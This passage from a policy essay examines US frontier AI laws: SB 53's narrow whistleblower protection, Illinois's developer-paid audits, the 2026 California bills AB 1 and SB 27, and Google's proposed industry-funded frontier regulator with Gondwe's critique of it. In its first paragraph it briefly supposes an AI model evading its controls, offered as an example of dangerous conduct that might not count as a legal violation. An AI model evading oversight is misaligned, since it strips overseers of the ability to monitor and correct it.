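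Employees can also alert the government, but SB 53's special protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed it. An older California law still protects other employees who report a violation. This protection is limited because much dangerous conduct would not violate SB 53. For example, a programmer outside the safety team who saw a model evade its controls might have no violation to report.

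The Axios report describes what employees believe about their own models, and they could be wrong. But if they are right, the most dangerous models of the next few years may have no public document under any of the three laws.

### What an Illinois auditor could find

Illinois's audits will be harder to satisfy with documents alone. The auditor must have relevant expertise, can't have a financial interest in the company, and will see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, and the company must then publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

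Unlike a framework posted on a website, an audit could reveal, for example, that a company skipped a test it had promised or that its safety chief had no say over releases. The question about senior staff's power seems especially useful, because the AI ethics workers in *Minimum Viable Ethics* complained mainly about their lack of authority.

But the auditor will check whether companies meet "their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company could get an excellent report by perfectly following a weak framework. The environmental standard ISO 14001 had the same gap. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although payment can't depend on the result. The developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or take documents away.

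It is also unclear who will carry out the audits. One critic told an Illinois committee that nothing he saw in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added requirements for auditors and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Requests from Anthropic, which will have to undergo these audits, and from others helped shape the amendments. The trade group TechNet still complained that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards.

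TechNet has a point, since Latham & Watkins expect financial auditors to lack knowledge of AI safety and safety researchers to lack auditing experience. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* says that an independent market for such checks does not yet exist, and concludes that the government should do them first. This would keep companies from picking their own examiners, but a state government would struggle to hire the people it needed.

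### Disclosure as a first step

Defenders of these laws see publishing a framework as a useful step, but do not claim that it makes a model safe. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws also hold developers to their safety commitments, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability.

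This is a reasonable defence. Before 2026, a company that skipped a promised safety test mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue it for that, or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also helps safety researchers inside the company, who can now tell a manager that skipping the test would be illegal. The manager could still change the framework, but would have to justify the change publicly.

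*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, argues that SB 53 should produce the evidence legislators need for later laws. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to manage the risks and gives the government ways to check their claims. But the report says that California still needs better evaluation of models and more information on serious incidents, so much of the system for checking those claims has yet to be built. Few people understand the law well, and of the report's writers, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

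CSIS offers a more political reason to accept disclosure laws. It finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" passed. If so, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was no frontier law. In most states, a narrow rule could therefore probably have displaced nothing stronger than a law like SB 53, which is worth having but leaves companies free to build whatever they like.

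Stricter laws may now have a better chance of passing. On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced two bills that go much further, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of both. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and development, delay their use of new models for that research, and potentially restrict how fast capabilities advance. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has joined a state senator in proposing "speed limits" on AI.

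SB 27 would limit capabilities directly, which none of the three existing laws does. Mowshowitz supports both bills but says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly. He credits events for the change in what legislators will consider. Events are a more likely cause than SB 53's reports, since the first yearly summary had not yet come out.

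AB 1 is also some evidence for the rival claim that narrow rules build capacity. Bauer-Kahan, an author of Adam's Law, has moved from a bill on auditing chatbots for children to one on strengthening the oversight of frontier models. But her committee had already reviewed SB 53 in 2025, so she may have been ready to write such a bill without working on chatbots.

### The opposite complaint about Google's plan

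Some critics worry about displacement in the other direction, where attention to catastrophes leads to neglect of everyday harms. They criticize Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026), which proposes a special regulator for frontier AI. The industry would fund the regulator, and a federal agency would oversee it. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers.

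At first, auditors would check each year whether every frontier developer had followed its own framework. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their reports, which would go to the regulator in confidence. Once the regulator had adopted technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves.

For everyday AI, Google would rely mainly on existing law, amended where necessary. It also wants some new federal rules, mostly for children. Chatbots would have to state that they are not sentient and direct users who ask about self-harm to sources of help, and they could not use gamified rewards.

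Google reasons that the two kinds of AI pose different risks and need different expertise. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a specialised regulator could pay high salaries and get its staff security clearances. Discrimination and fraud are illegal with or without AI, and courts have long experience with both.

Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, replies that this division determines in advance which harms will get attention. Existing laws usually depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, but everyday AI can do harm through many small decisions. A manager may use software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, and a worker may lose out without being able to point to any one unlawful decision. Gondwe accepts that frontier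 AI needs expert regulators, but wants the new body to have a board on which most members represent the public, and to publish summaries of the audits.

Gondwe is probably right that some everyday harms escape existing law. But the weak enforcement of New York City's law on hiring software suggests that a new law aimed at them may do no better.

It is less clear that a frontier regulator would make the neglect worse. California passed its first chatbot law soon after SB 53 and a stricter one the next year. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI's existential risks did not generally make people less worried about its immediate harms. Colorado weakened its AI discrimination law even though it had no frontier law to draw attention away from it.

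A separate regulator also has the advantage that Michael Taylor saw in splitting up financial regulation, since its staff would not have to choose between preventing catastrophes and handling customer complaints. But Taylor's plan included a second regulator to protect consumers, and Google's plan has no equivalent for everyday AI.

Court records could help settle whether existing law is enough. Google's case would be stronger if workers and customers harmed by AI won about as often as people with similar complaints that did not involve AI. Gondwe's would be stronger if those workers and customers kept losing because nobody could identify the decision that hurt them. To show that frontier regulation also displaces other protections, critics would need evidence such as a consumer agency losing staff to the frontier regulator, or legislators dropping a bill on hiring software because they thought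 the new regulator had dealt with AI.
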